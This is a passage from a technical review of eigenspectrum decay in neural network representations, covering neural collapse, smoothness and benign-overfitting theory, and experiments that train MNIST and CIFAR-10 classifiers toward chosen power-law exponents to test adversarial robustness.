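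Nakamuta and Teramae tested the theory on a network with ReLU units, 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 8,192 hidden units, again with α = β = 1. In the feature-learning regime the exponent rose from 1 to 2 over a limited range of ranks, and in the lazy regime it stayed at 1. The agreement is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the data were synthetic, the teacher's directions matched those of the input, and the spectra came from the values before the ReLU, which are still a linear function of the input.

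The theory also fails to predict the flat intermediate layers on CIFAR-10. Every exponent it allows is at least α, but in ResNet-20 the exponent fell from 1.35 at the input to 0.33. One possible reason, which neither paper tests, is that the teacher in the model always depends most on the directions in which the inputs vary most. Recognizing objects may depend more on fine detail, which lies in low-variance directions, and amplifying those directions would flatten the spectrum.

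### Classification and neural collapse

Learning can reshape eigenvalues across a wide range of ranks only if the model has at least as many outputs as inputs. Most image classifiers have far fewer outputs than inputs. With ten classes, the targets span at most ten directions, so we should expect a handful of large eigenvalues followed by a drop.

The extreme case is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found by training classifiers long after they had stopped making errors on the training images. They split the covariance of the last layer into two parts,

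C = C_between + C_within,

where C_between is the covariance of the class means and C_within is the average spread of images around the mean of their own class. As training continued, C_within shrank towards zero relative to C_between. The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) for K classes. The pattern appeared in three types of network on seven datasets, including ImageNet.

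In this arrangement, K equally long vectors at equal angles spread evenly over K − 1 dimensions, so a fully collapsed layer has K − 1 equal eigenvalues and the rest are zero. For CIFAR-10, there are nine equal eigenvalues, so the participation ratio and the entropy-based rank are both exactly 9, and there is no decay to fit an exponent to. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simplified linear models first, informally derives why the features of a linear classifier should collapse to as many dimensions as there are classes.

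Real networks stop short of this limit, but their spectra have the predicted shape. In *Robust Feature Inference* (2023), the eigenvalues of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers drop sharply at the number of classes. In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020), Papyan looked for the cause of such large eigenvalues by removing parts of the matrix and recomputing the spectrum. Removing the class-mean component eliminated the large eigenvalues, and removing the within-class component eliminated the bulk of small ones. The class means also separated from the bulk gradually with depth, so the drop is sharpest in the last layers.

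The fit window leaves out the variance between class means, which matters most for the network's decision. The exponents of 1.40 to 1.53 in the last layers of the CIFAR-10 networks therefore mostly reflect variation within classes.

Neural collapse also counts against the idea that a good network needs a power law. During the collapse, the last layer's spectrum moves away from 1/n, yet Papyan and colleagues report that accuracy on new images and adversarial robustness both tended to improve. This doesn't prove that the collapse caused the improvement, since both happened as training went on.

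### A network that lost its power law

*Why all roads don't lead to Rome* follows one ResNet-18 as its loss function changes. The network was first trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a self-supervised method called Barlow Twins. This method computes the correlation between every output for one altered version of an image and every output for another. The loss pushes each output's correlation with itself across the two versions towards 1, so that the alterations don't matter, and all other correlations towards 0, so that different outputs carry different information. At every checkpoint, the last layer's spectrum fitted a power law with an R² above 0.9.

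The researchers then used the labels to train a linear probe, which leaves the spectrum unchanged, and to fine-tune all the weights to classify the images. Fine-tuning improved accuracy by at least 5% over the probe, and the power-law fit broke down as fine-tuning continued. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 20%, and the spectrum again no longer fitted a power law.

Their explanation is that a network keeps the image properties that its loss rewards. Barlow Twins rewards any property that the alterations leave unchanged, so the network keeps many properties, with widely differing variances. Classification rewards only the properties that identify the class, so the spectrum should have substantial variance in the directions that encode them and fall sharply after those directions.

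This agrees well with neural collapse, but the fit window, which runs from rank 10 to about rank 100, complicates the ImageNet-100 result. The means of 100 classes can occupy 99 directions. If the eigenvalues in those directions became nearly equal, the spectrum would be flat across almost the whole window. R² can be low for a flat spectrum even if a horizontal line describes it well, so a poor fit could mean an exponent near 0 across the window.

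That can't explain the result on CIFAR-10, where the class means occupy only nine directions and the window starts just after them. This result is harder to reconcile with that of Paquette and colleagues, whose networks also learned CIFAR-10 from labels but kept a good power-law fit beyond rank 10. Their networks trained from scratch for 50 epochs (passes through the data), whereas the ResNet-18 was fine-tuned for 200 epochs after pretraining. Longer training may have taken the collapse further, but no experiment here separates its effect from that of pretraining.

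The accuracy gain is also weak evidence about the spectrum. Fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while the probe adjusts only the final layer, so fine-tuning would probably be more accurate whatever happened to the eigenvalues. The experiment shows that a network can lose its power law and still become more accurate on the task it is trained for. It doesn't test whether the fine-tuned network became worse at other tasks, where a more general representation should help.

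### Comparing exponents between networks

A layer's exponent depends on the images, the architecture, the loss function, the layer's depth and how long the network has trained. Any of these can shift it by as much as the differences researchers hope to explain. Layer exponents in the trained ResNet-20 range from 0.33 to 1.40.

Comparing networks trained by different methods is therefore risky. Suppose a new training method produces a more accurate network with an exponent closer to 1. The method may also slow down learning, so that the network is at an earlier stage when training stops, or it may keep the last layer from collapsing onto the class means. In either case, the exponent and the accuracy could both change without one causing the other, even if both networks have the same architecture and were trained on the same images.

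Researchers can easily reduce some of these confounds by comparing networks at the same layer and training loss, reporting the exponents of the input and the untrained network alongside that of the trained one, and subtracting the class means before computing the covariance. If the difference in exponents disappears after these steps, the spectrum is unlikely to be the reason one network performs better.

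## What theory says about spectral decay, smoothness and generalization

Comparisons between trained networks are easily confounded, so it helps to have theoretical reasons why a 1/n spectrum should be beneficial. Researchers usually give two mathematical ones. First, if the spectrum decays too slowly, a layer's response changes abruptly with its input. Second, the spectrum affects how well a linear readout (a weighted sum of the units, such as a linear probe) learns from a limited number of noisy examples. Both arguments single out exponents near 1, but for unrelated reasons and under different assumptions.

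### Slow decay makes the response rough

The theorem in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* is about inputs that lie on a d-dimensional manifold, meaning d numbers are enough to describe how an input differs from its neighbours. Photographs of one object on a turntable form a one-dimensional manifold, a circle, because only the angle changes. If the camera can also move up and down, d is 2.

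Any response to such inputs is a sum of waves over the manifold, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. The number of waves with a frequency below F grows as F^d, so the nth wave in order of frequency has a frequency of about n^(1/d). For d = 2 this is the same count that gave √n for the spatial frequencies of images, although the waves here run over the set of inputs and not across a single picture. Differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency. If the nth wave has variance λ_n, it therefore adds about λ_n · n^(2/d) to the mean squared gradient, which measures how much the response changes, on average over inputs, for a small change in the input. The total is

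Σ λ_n n^(2/d).

With λ_n = n^(−α), the terms fall as n^(−(α − 2/d)), and their sum is finite only if

α > 1 + 2/d.

The lower bound on the decay exponent, 1 + 2/d, is 3 for d = 1, 2 for d = 2, 1.25 for d = 8 and 1.1 for d = 20. Complex inputs therefore allow slower decay, and the bound approaches 1 as d grows. Nassar and colleagues state the bound for the limit of infinitely many neurons, where the eigenvalues must decay faster than n^(−(1 + 2/d)) for the response to be continuous and differentiable.

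A talk abstract on the website of the École normale supérieure describes the same bound geometrically. A smooth map turns a curve into another curve, but a rough one can turn it into a set with a fractal dimension above 1, like a coastline. If the responses lie in a set of fractal dimension d, a power law with exponent 1 + 2/d limits their variances. The abstract adds that the researchers showed mice stimulus sets of different dimensions and found that the responses reached the bound each time, so the mouse code would be about as rough as the theorem permits. However, this conclusion depends on accurate exponents, and Pospisil and Pillow found that the estimator used in 2019 makes spectra look flatter than they are.

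A 1/n spectrum, which has an exponent of exactly 1, never satisfies the condition, even for very complex inputs. The terms of the sum are then n^(−1 + 2/d), and the sum diverges for every finite d. The limit for complex inputs is slightly above 1, at 1 + 2/d, but d is hard to measure. When Nassar and colleagues applied the theorem to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they acknowledged that its d is unknown and assumed it was large enough for 1 + 2/d to be about 1. For the bound to be within 0.01 of 1, d would have to be at least 200, and an MNIST image has only 784 pixels. The tail exponent of 1.2 from the mouse reanalysis would be exactly at the bound for d = 10.

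### Two layers with the same spectrum

The condition is necessary for smoothness but not sufficient. The derivation above assigns the largest variance to the lowest frequency, the second largest to the next lowest, and so on, which gives the smallest possible mean squared gradient. If the sum is infinite even for this assignment, every response with that spectrum is rough. A finite sum shows only that some response with that spectrum is smooth, and a given network's response may still be rough.

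For example, let the inputs be angles θ on a circle, and take a layer with 100 units. Unit k has the activation √(2v_k) · cos(kθ), which has variance v_k and a mean squared derivative of k²v_k. The units are uncorrelated, so the variances v_k are the eigenvalues. If v_k = k^(−2), each unit adds 1 to the layer's mean squared gradient, for a total of 100.

Reversing the variances gives frequency 100 a variance of 1, frequency 99 a variance of 1/4, and frequency 1 a variance of 1/10,000. The eigenspectrum doesn't change, so neither do α, the participation ratio or any other measure computed from the eigenvalues. But the mean squared gradient is now about 15,731, of which frequency 100 contributes 10,000.

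A steeper spectrum doesn't prevent the problem. With variances of k^(−4) in reverse order, the gradient is still about 10,800. This layer's exponent of 4 satisfies the bound for a circle, which is 3, but the layer is about 108 times rougher than the first layer, whose exponent of 2 violates the bound.

Real networks are unlikely to reverse their frequencies this neatly. A random layer tends to preserve the order of its input directions, and in natural images coarse patterns have the most variance, so large eigenvalues often correspond to low frequencies. But this has to be checked in each network, because it can't be inferred from the spectrum alone.

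### From smoothness to adversarial robustness

The example also relies on the theorem being about infinitely many units. Any finite layer of differentiable units has a finite gradient, and nothing abrupt happens in it when α crosses the bound. For d = 10 and λ_n = 1/n (α = 1, below the bound), the sum is about 15 with 1,000 units and 75 with a million. For α = 1.3, above the bound, it is about 5.6 and 8.1. The smaller exponent gives a rougher response at both widths, provided the frequencies are in the favourable order. But with α = 1, a thousandfold increase in width makes the response only about five times rougher.

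An adversarial attacker also looks for the worst change, whereas the theorem is about the average. Suppose the response is 100 times steeper than usual for one input in every 10,000. Those inputs add 100²/10,000 = 1 times the usual squared gradient to the mean, which only doubles it, but an attacker needs roughly a hundredth of the usual perturbation to exploit them.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only changes along the input manifold, while an attacker can change any pixel. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in every image. If we multiply all the weights from one corner pixel by a million, no activation changes for any digit in the dataset, so the spectrum stays the same. But an attacker can now change the response enormously by slightly brightening that pixel. Training on these images won't correct this, even with a penalty on the eigenvalues, because the weights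 from a pixel that is always zero don't affect the activations.

α does not measure the scale of the activations or their distance from a decision boundary. Suppose a layer's response changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input, and the activations for some image are at distance m from the nearest boundary of the classifier above it. No perturbation smaller than m/L can change the prediction. Multiplying all activations by ten raises L tenfold and every eigenvalue a hundredfold but leaves α unchanged. If the classifier's weights shrink to match, m also grows tenfold, and the network is as robust as before. A training penalty could reduce L but shrink m by a larger factor, which would weaken the guarantee even though the response is smoother.

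The theorem also treats everything between the input and the chosen layer as a single function. If the last hidden layer responds smoothly, the spectra of earlier layers don't matter for the theorem. Nassar and colleagues doubted that these layers are so unimportant, which is one reason they imposed spectra on several layers in their experiments.

### When fitting noise does no harm

The other argument starts from a puzzle about overfitting. Deep networks can reach almost zero training error on partly wrong labels and still make reasonable predictions, though we would normally expect a model that matches noisy labels exactly to predict badly. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long et al., 2019) studies when this can happen in a much simpler model.

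Their model predicts a number y from a vector x, which we can take to be the activations of a frozen layer. The best linear prediction is xᵀθ*, and the labels also contain noise with variance at least σ². There are n training examples and more than n directions, so many weight vectors fit every label exactly, noise included. Bartlett and colleagues analyse the one with the smallest norm,

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

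where X has one training input per row and y is now the vector of labels. They call overfitting benign if the predictions of θ̂ become as good as those of θ* when n grows.

Fitting the noise has to change the weights somehow. If there are many directions with little variance, the readout can spread these changes thinly over them. A new input has small values in those directions, unrelated to the values in the training set, so their effects on its prediction mostly cancel. The number of such directions, and how equal their variances are, determines how well this works. Bartlett and colleagues measure this with two effective ranks of the tail beyond the first k eigenvalues:

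r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i) / λ_{k+1}, and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i².

R_0 is the participation ratio of the whole spectrum, and R_k is the participation ratio after removing the k largest eigenvalues. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. The expected harm from noise is then at least a constant times

σ² · (k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

and, with high probability, it is also no more than a larger constant times this expression if the noise has no heavy tails. The readout estimates the first k* directions in the ordinary way, and each adds an error of order 1/n. The remaining directions absorb the leftover noise, at a cost that falls as their effective number R_{k*} rises. There is also an error from estimating the true weights from limited data. When r_0 is smaller than n, the main term in its upper bound is ‖θ*‖² λ₁ √(r_0/n).

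Keeping these two errors small requires opposite spectra. The table gives their values for 1,000 training examples and 100,000 directions, with λ_k = k^(−α), b = 1 and the other constants left out.

| α | k* | R_{k*} | Noise: k*/n + n/R_{k*} | Signal: √(r_0/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 37,400 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 154 | 6,480 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 539 | 3,710 | 0.81 | 0.05 |

A slowly decaying spectrum limits the error from fitting noise but makes the true weights hard to estimate, and fast decay does the reverse. If the noise and the signal have the same strength, α = 1 has the lowest total of the three. If the noise variance is a tenth of that, α = 1.5 is slightly lower, at 0.13 against 0.14. These totals are only illustrative, since the theorem doesn't specify the constants and the signal term is an upper bound. But they show why the best exponent depends on how noisy the labels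 are.

### The exact role of 1/n

Bartlett and colleagues get a sharper result by fixing an infinite spectrum and letting n grow. If

λ_k = k^(−α) · ln^(−β)(k + 1),

overfitting is benign if and only if α = 1 and β > 1. The eigenvalues must decay just fast enough for their sum to be finite. A plain 1/n spectrum has β = 0, so it fails the condition, as does any spectrum with α = 1.2.

This also means a fitted exponent of 1 isn't evidence of a benign spectrum. For β = 2, the local exponent is about 1 + 2/ln n, which is 1.43 at rank 100 and 1.22 at rank 10,000. A regression over ranks 11 to 500, the window used for the mouse recordings, would give an exponent of about 1.4.

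A plain power law can be benign in infinite dimensions if its exponent changes with the number of examples, n. For an exponent of 1 + a, Bartlett and colleagues show that the excess error is on the order of 1/(an) + a, as long as this is below 1. Ignoring constants, this is smallest when a = 1/√n, which gives an exponent of 1.1 for 100 examples and 1.01 for 10,000. This is the strongest theoretical support for exponents slightly above 1, although it requires infinitely many directions.

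A network layer has finitely many eigenvalues, so their sum is always finite and they can decay more slowly than in the infinite case. Suppose they follow a power law with exponent α over p directions, and there are n training examples. For α between 0 and 1, overfitting is benign when p grows faster than n but more slowly than n^(1/(1 − α)), which is n² for α = 0.5. Benign overfitting is much harder to get with α = 1, because the logarithm of p must grow faster than √n but more slowly than n. With 10,000 examples, e^(√n) is already about 10⁴³, far beyond the width of any layer. For a fixed α above 1, overfitting is never benign, whatever p is.

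Overfitting can also be benign when the spectrum isn't a power law. In another example from Bartlett and colleagues, the leading eigenvalues fall exponentially and then level off at a small constant floor ε that extends over p directions. Overfitting is benign in this case if p is much larger than n and the floor's total variance, εp, is small compared with n but not exponentially small. They regard constant or slowly decaying eigenvalues in a very large but finite number of dimensions as the more generic case, and the narrow condition near 1/n as unusual.

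They don't claim that these theorems apply to deep networks. The proof assumes that the components of x along different eigenvectors are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated. They point out that this assumption fails even for very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their weights, which are the simplest case to analyse. It fails completely in the turntable example, because every activation depends on the same angle.

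### An argument for a middle range

Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *α-ReQ*, used this work to motivate α as a label-free measure of representation quality. They restate the infinite-dimensional result as a claim that generalization is good if and only if α = 1, up to polylogarithmic factors. Their restatement omits the requirement that β > 1, although they note that the condition may be looser in finite dimensions. They also prove two results for readouts trained by gradient descent.

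Agrawal and colleagues show that training time grows as N^α, where N is the number of training examples and α is the exponent of the eigenvalues' power-law decay, because the readout learns slowest along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue. For N = 1,000, N^α is about 32 when α = 0.5, 1,000 when α = 1 and a million when α = 2. They also derive an upper bound on generalization error that grows with the share of variance beyond a cutoff rank. With 1,000 eigenvalues and a cutoff at rank 100, that share is 70%, 31% and 0.6% for the same three exponents. They conclude that α should be neither too large nor too small.

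That seems reasonable, but nothing special happens at α = 1 in either result. The best compromise depends on how long training lasts. Training time matters less if the target doesn't depend on the slowest directions, because the readout then has nothing to learn along them. A larger upper bound on the error doesn't necessarily mean a larger error.

Agrawal and colleagues also simulated linear regression with Gaussian inputs and found the best generalization near α = 1. For larger exponents, both training and test error were high, so slow optimization probably explains at least part of the poor results. Benign overfitting concerns readouts that fit their training data perfectly, which these did not.

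### The target matters as much as the spectrum

Benign overfitting means that fitting the noise adds little test error, though the total error may still be high. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) compares a readout that fits every label with one tuned to use the best amount of regularization. If R_k is large relative to n for some small k, the two predict almost equally well. The analysis does not depend on the target's coefficients, so this holds even when the tuned readout cannot learn the target and both are useless.

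The eigenvalues do matter for the error itself. In *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) calculated learning curves, which give the error as a function of the number of training examples. Kernel regression predicts from the similarities between inputs. If the similarity is the dot product of two activation vectors, kernel regression is the same as fitting a linear readout, and the relevant eigenvalues are those of the activation covariance, provided the activations are centred. Their calculation approximates the average error instead of bounding it, and is valid for finite samples and without regularization.

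Without regularization, curves of this kind can be written with a threshold κ, chosen so that

Σ λ_i / (λ_i + κ) = n.

Let a_i be the part of the target's variance along eigenvector i. The expected squared error on new, noisy labels is then approximately

E = [σ² + Σ a_i · (κ / (λ_i + κ))²] / (1 − γ), with γ = (1/n) Σ (λ_i / (λ_i + κ))².

The readout learns directions whose eigenvalues are well above κ and misses those well below it. Adding examples lowers κ, so the readout learns directions roughly in order of variance, from largest to smallest. The numerator depends on the target through the a_i. The denominator depends only on the spectrum and n, and it determines how much fitting the labels exactly amplifies the error. Benign overfitting requires γ to be close to 0.

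The next table gives the error for a layer with 1,000 eigenvalues, λ_n = n^(−α), and 100 noise-free examples. In each row, the target lies along a single eigenvector. Errors are percentages of the target's variance, so always predicting the mean would give an error of 100%.

| Target lies along | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector 1 | 14% | 0.2% | Below 0.001% |
| Eigenvector 10 | 45% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
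| Eigenvector 100 | 82% | 83% | 100% |
| Eigenvector 1,000 | 103% | 129% | 206% |

With α fixed at 1, the readout's error ranges from 0.2% to 129% depending on which directions the target depends on. As with reversing the frequencies on the circle, changing those directions leaves the spectrum intact but can determine whether the readout learns anything. The best exponent also depends on the target. Steep decay gives the lowest error if the target depends on the first ten directions, and slow decay does if it depends on the last ones, though the error can still be high. None of the four rows has its lowest error at α = 1.

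Label noise can reverse this ranking. Noise of variance σ² adds 0.16σ² to the excess error for α = 0.5, 0.36σ² for α = 1 and 1.08σ² for α = 2. If the target lies along eigenvector 10 and the noise variance equals the target's, the excess errors are 61%, 46% and 108% of the target's variance, so α = 1 is the best of the three. If the noise variance is a tenth as large, they are 47%, 13% and 11%, and α = 2 is best again. A 1/n spectrum can therefore be a good compromise when labels are very noisy and the target lies at a suitable position in the spectrum, but neither condition holds for every task.

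Alignment between the target and the spectrum also helps explain why neural collapse need not hurt accuracy. In a collapsed layer, almost all of the target lies in the few directions with large eigenvalues, so the layer can generalize well on its own task without power-law eigenvalue decay. The same layer would be poorly suited to a new task that depends on differences within the original classes, because the new target would lie in the low-variance directions.

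### The two arguments do not combine

In infinite dimensions, smoothness and benign overfitting require different values of the decay exponent α. Smoothness requires α to be greater than 1 + 2/d for inputs of dimension d, while benign overfitting with a fixed spectrum requires α to be exactly 1, with the extra logarithmic factor. Even with that factor, the two conditions can't both hold, because the sum of n^(−1 + 2/d) · ln^(−β)(n + 1) diverges for every finite d and every β. They approach each other only as d goes to infinity.

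The conflict comes partly from the benign-overfitting theorem's assumption of independent components. A number chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has infinitely many independent binary digits, so one input dimension can in principle supply infinitely many independent activations. But tiny changes in the number flip the later digits, so these activations wouldn't respond smoothly to the input. A layer that does respond smoothly to low-dimensional inputs has strongly dependent activations, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

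In a finite network, moving α to 1 could therefore help or hurt either smoothness or generalization. If the exponent starts at 0.5, raising it shifts variance towards the leading directions. This makes the response smoother if those directions have low frequencies, and it improves the readout if they carry the target and the labels aren't too noisy. If the exponent starts at 2, lowering it to 1 does the opposite. Training that changes the eigenvalues can also change the eigenvectors, the scale of the activations and the distance to the decision boundary. Experiments that impose an exponent need to measure these too before any gain in robustness can be attributed to the spectrum.

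## Training networks toward a chosen spectral exponent

When two trained networks differ in both spectrum and robustness, almost anything in their training could explain the difference in robustness. A more direct test keeps the architecture and data fixed and adds a penalty that pulls a layer's eigenvalues towards a power law with a chosen exponent α. Two groups have run this test on small image classifiers. Nassar and colleagues pulled α towards 1, which made their networks harder to attack. Gerum and colleagues tried a range of targets and found that most of their networks were hardest to attack with α at 2 or 3. The results also disagree about which way to change an ordinary network's spectrum, since the first penalty spread the variance over more dimensions and the second worked best when it concentrated the variance in fewer.

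### A penalty anchored at rank 10

Nassar and colleagues add a spectral term to the usual classification loss. For a layer with N units, the term is

R = (β/N) · Σ_{n≥τ} [(λ_n/γ_n − 1)² + max(0, λ_n/γ_n − 1)].

Here γ_n = κ·n^(−α) is the target for the nth eigenvalue, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The exponent α is 1 for every layer, and κ is set so that the target equals the actual eigenvalue at rank τ = 10, where the power law begins in the mouse recordings. The penalty is therefore zero whenever the eigenvalues from the tenth onward fall as 1/n, however large the first nine are. The differences between the means of ten digit classes can lie entirely within the first nine eigenvectors, so the penalty probably acts mostly on variation within classes, although that wasn't the reason for choosing rank 10.

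The squared term penalizes eigenvalues on either side of the target. The other term adds a penalty for eigenvalues above it because, by the smoothness theorem, a representation cannot be smooth if its eigenvalues decay too slowly. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Nassar and colleagues was puzzled that a paper about 1/n would use a loss that favours faster decay. The squared term alone favours faster decay, since an eigenvalue of zero adds only 1 to it, while the contribution of an eigenvalue above the target has no upper limit. For a layer of 2,000 units, the total penalty is about 0.95β for a spectrum that falls as n^(−2) after rank 10, and about 91β for one that falls as n^(−0.5), with 82β of that coming from the squared term.

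Computing the eigenvalues takes time proportional to N³, which is too slow to repeat for every batch (the group of images used for one weight update). Nassar and colleagues therefore compute the eigenvectors once per epoch from the whole training set. For each batch, they measure the variance along each stored eigenvector and use these variances as the eigenvalues. This is exact only if the weights don't change between eigenvector computations, so they trained with a low learning rate of 10⁻⁴. If the eigenvectors drift, each stored direction mixes large and small variances, which distorts the small ones most. In a layer with eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1, a rotation of 10° raises the measured value of the smaller one to 0.154, so the penalty acts on a spectrum flatter than the true one.

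They also state that a batch must be at least as large as the widest layer, and they used batches 1.5 times that size. The reviewers found batches of 1,500 to 3,500 images in the code for the fully connected networks and 6,000 for the convolutional one. The rule makes sense for eigenvalues computed from the batch itself, which are much more spread out than the true eigenvalues when the batch is small. The reason for applying it to variances along fixed directions is less clear, because each is an ordinary sample variance. For Gaussian activations and a batch of B images, the relative error of each variance is about √(2/B), or 2.6% for 3,000 images and 12.5% for 128. Smaller batches should make the penalty noisier without biasing it much.

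The meta-review of Nassar and colleagues' paper asked for some empirical justification of both the batch size and the frozen eigenvectors. The batch size matters because the rule for setting it makes the method impractical for large networks. A flattened layer of 802,816 units, like the convolutional layer in the earlier example, would need batches of 1.2 million images, roughly the whole ImageNet training set.

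### The gain on MNIST

All experiments use MNIST digits, with three random seeds per network. Nassar and colleagues tried β = 1, 2 and 5 and report the best of these in their main results. One reviewer noted that the choice of β had little effect on the spectrum and suggested trying a wider range.

The simplest network has one hidden layer of 2,000 sigmoid units with batch normalization, which standardizes each unit's values over the batch. With the penalty, its spectrum followed 1/n closely, and it took many more dimensions to capture 90% of the variance than in the ordinary network. The penalized network was also clearly more accurate under FGSM and PGD attacks, although it had never trained on attacked images. Nassar and colleagues acknowledge that the results are far below those of the best defences.

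A linear layer could not have satisfied this penalty. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a linear layer has at most 784 nonzero eigenvalues, but 17.5% of the variance in a 1/n tail from rank 10 to rank 2,000 lies beyond rank 784. The units have to respond nonlinearly to produce that variance, and the easiest way to make them do so is to increase the weights. Large weights also saturate sigmoid units, which makes their gradients almost vanish, and both attacks depend on gradients. Part of the measured gain in robustness could therefore come from the attacks working less well, a problem known as gradient masking.

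One reviewer dismissed the possibility that the attacks had failed, because accuracy fell to zero as the attacks grew stronger. That is good evidence against a complete failure, but it doesn't rule out a partial failure at small ε, where the penalized network had its advantage.

### Whitening a middle layer

Two deeper networks were used to test whether the layers before the last one matter. The first is a multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers of 1,000 units. The second is a convolutional network with two convolutional layers (16 and 32 channels) and a fully connected layer of 1,000 units. Neither uses batch normalization, dropout or any other regularization.

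Nassar and colleagues deliberately spoiled the second hidden layer by whitening it. They replaced its activations x with

x̃ = R⁻¹(x − μ), where RRᵀ = C,

which gives every direction the same variance and so a flat spectrum. In the perceptron, this lowered robustness to both attacks. They then penalized the last hidden layer of the whitened network, and its tail did become 1/n, but the network was no more robust than before. An attack that succeeds in the second layer apparently carries through a well-behaved third one.

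The experiment shows that a good last layer can't make up for a bad middle layer, but it is weaker evidence about flat spectra in general. Whitening divides the activation along each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. If the first eigenvalue is a million times the last, whitening amplifies the last direction a thousand times more than the first. Activations hardly vary along that last direction across training images, but an attacker can push them along it. A network that learned a flat spectrum without whitening would not necessarily have this weakness.

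In the perceptron, penalizing only the last layer did not improve robustness, even without whitening. Penalizing all three hidden layers did, although the earlier layers' spectra moved towards 1/n without reaching it. In the convolutional network, penalizing the last layer was enough, and penalizing the other layers too made little difference. Results from two small networks are not enough to explain why the architectures differ.

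Nassar and colleagues also examined sensitivity maps, which show how each pixel affects each eigenvalue of the last layer. The penalty produced smoother maps with more global features, which the researchers took as a sign that the network had learned better features. But penalizing only the perceptron's last layer improved the maps without improving robustness, so a smooth map is poor evidence that a network is robust.

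### Penalizing the gradient instead

For comparison, Nassar and colleagues trained the same deep networks with Jacobian regularization, which directly penalizes how strongly the loss responds to the input. In the form they used, the penalty is

(β_J/B) · Σ ‖∂L/∂s‖²,

summed over the B images s in a batch, with β_J = 0.01. It doesn't mention the spectrum at all, and it made both networks considerably more robust to the attacks than the spectral penalty did. The gap narrowed for images with added white noise, where the convolutional network did better with the spectral penalty.

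The Jacobian-regularized networks did not have 1/n spectra. Nassar and colleagues concluded that networks with a 1/n spectrum are robust but that robust networks don't need one. The second claim follows from the comparison with Jacobian regularization. The first is hard to reconcile with the perceptron whose last layer had a 1/n tail but no extra robustness, unless it applies only to networks penalized in every layer. A reviewer called a 1/n representation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for robustness.

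The Jacobian result also needs some caution, because the penalty shrinks the same gradient that FGSM and PGD use. A reviewer noticed that the Jacobian-regularized network's accuracy never reached zero in the plots and asked for a test with larger perturbations, since a large enough one should defeat any classifier.

Another option is to limit how much each layer can stretch its input. *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (2024) penalizes the largest singular value of each weight matrix up to the feature layer. The penalty does not set a target for the eigenvalues of the activations. Over ten seeds of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it increased both accuracy and the average size of the perturbation needed to change a prediction. Like the Jacobian penalty, it acts on the network's sensitivity to its input, which the exponent affects only indirectly.

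The reviewers objected mainly to the dataset, because digits on a black background have little in common with the natural images shown to the mice. Two reviewers asked for experiments on natural images, and one of them suggested CIFAR-10. The meta-reviewer did not accept that this would require too much computation, suggested shrinking the images if necessary, and called the paper borderline before recommending acceptance. One reviewer also noted that the Jacobian-regularized spectra decayed much faster than 1/n and asked what would happen with a target exponent above 1.

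### Varying the target

Gerum and colleagues ran that experiment two years later. Their penalty is simpler:

loss = β · |α − α_target|,

where α is the slope fitted to the eigenvalues within a window. The penalty constrains only the fitted slope, so a bent spectrum can satisfy it. To raise α, training can enlarge the first eigenvalues in the window or shrink the last ones. They used β = 0.1 (weak) and β = 1 (strong), with targets from about 0.6 to 5. All hidden units are tanh units, and the architectures otherwise resemble those of Nassar and colleagues.

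For each of the four combinations of network and dataset, they chose an attack strength that roughly halved the accuracy.

| Network and data | ε | Best accuracy | Best robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, MNIST | 0.05 | α ≈ 3, weak penalty | Higher α, strong penalty |
| Three hidden layers, MNIST | 0.05 | α ≈ 2.4, weak penalty | α ≈ 2, strong penalty |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.1 | Lower α, but no better than without a penalty | No clear peak |
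| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | α below 1, weak penalty | α ≈ 3, strong penalty |

The results are clearest for the dense networks. A weak penalty whose target matched the ordinary network's exponent left robustness unchanged, so adding the weak penalty does not by itself affect robustness. Raising the target above that exponent made the network more robust. The abstract also reports that the convolutional network was most robust on MNIST at low exponents, but the results show no pronounced maximum.

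On CIFAR-10, networks were most accurate with slow eigenvalue decay and most robust with fast decay. This is the trade-off between detail and stability proposed in the mouse study, but neither optimum is at an exponent of 1, and a network designer has to decide whether accuracy or robustness matters more.

The accuracy differences on MNIST are small. In the shallow network, validation accuracy ranged only from 93% to 95%, which is low given that logistic regression gets about 92%. The networks were probably far from fully trained, because 50 epochs with batches of 2,500 images amount to only about 1,200 weight updates, and the learning rate was 10⁻⁴. Exponents change during training, so the best target after 1,200 updates may not be the best after 100,000.

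The measured exponents are also likely to be somewhat too high, because the batch of 2,500 images is only slightly larger than the layer of 2,000 units. At this ratio, even if every true eigenvalue were 1, the batch eigenvalues would range from about 0.01 to 3.6. This bias could shift the optimum a little, but it is unlikely to turn a true exponent of 1 into a measured exponent of 3 over low ranks.

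Gerum and colleagues suggest that their networks benefit from few dimensions because they do one narrow task, while a brain handles many. This is consistent with neural collapse, where ten classes need only nine directions. Gerum and colleagues also distinguish networks that arrive at an exponent near 1 from networks forced to have one. Good training might produce α ≈ 1 as a by-product, in which case imposing it would not reproduce the benefit. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning As Neural Manifold Packing* (2025) shows that networks can reach α ≈ 1 without a target exponent. Features from its self-supervised method, *CLAMP*, had an exponent of 1.013 on ImageNet-1K images.

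### Why the two studies disagree
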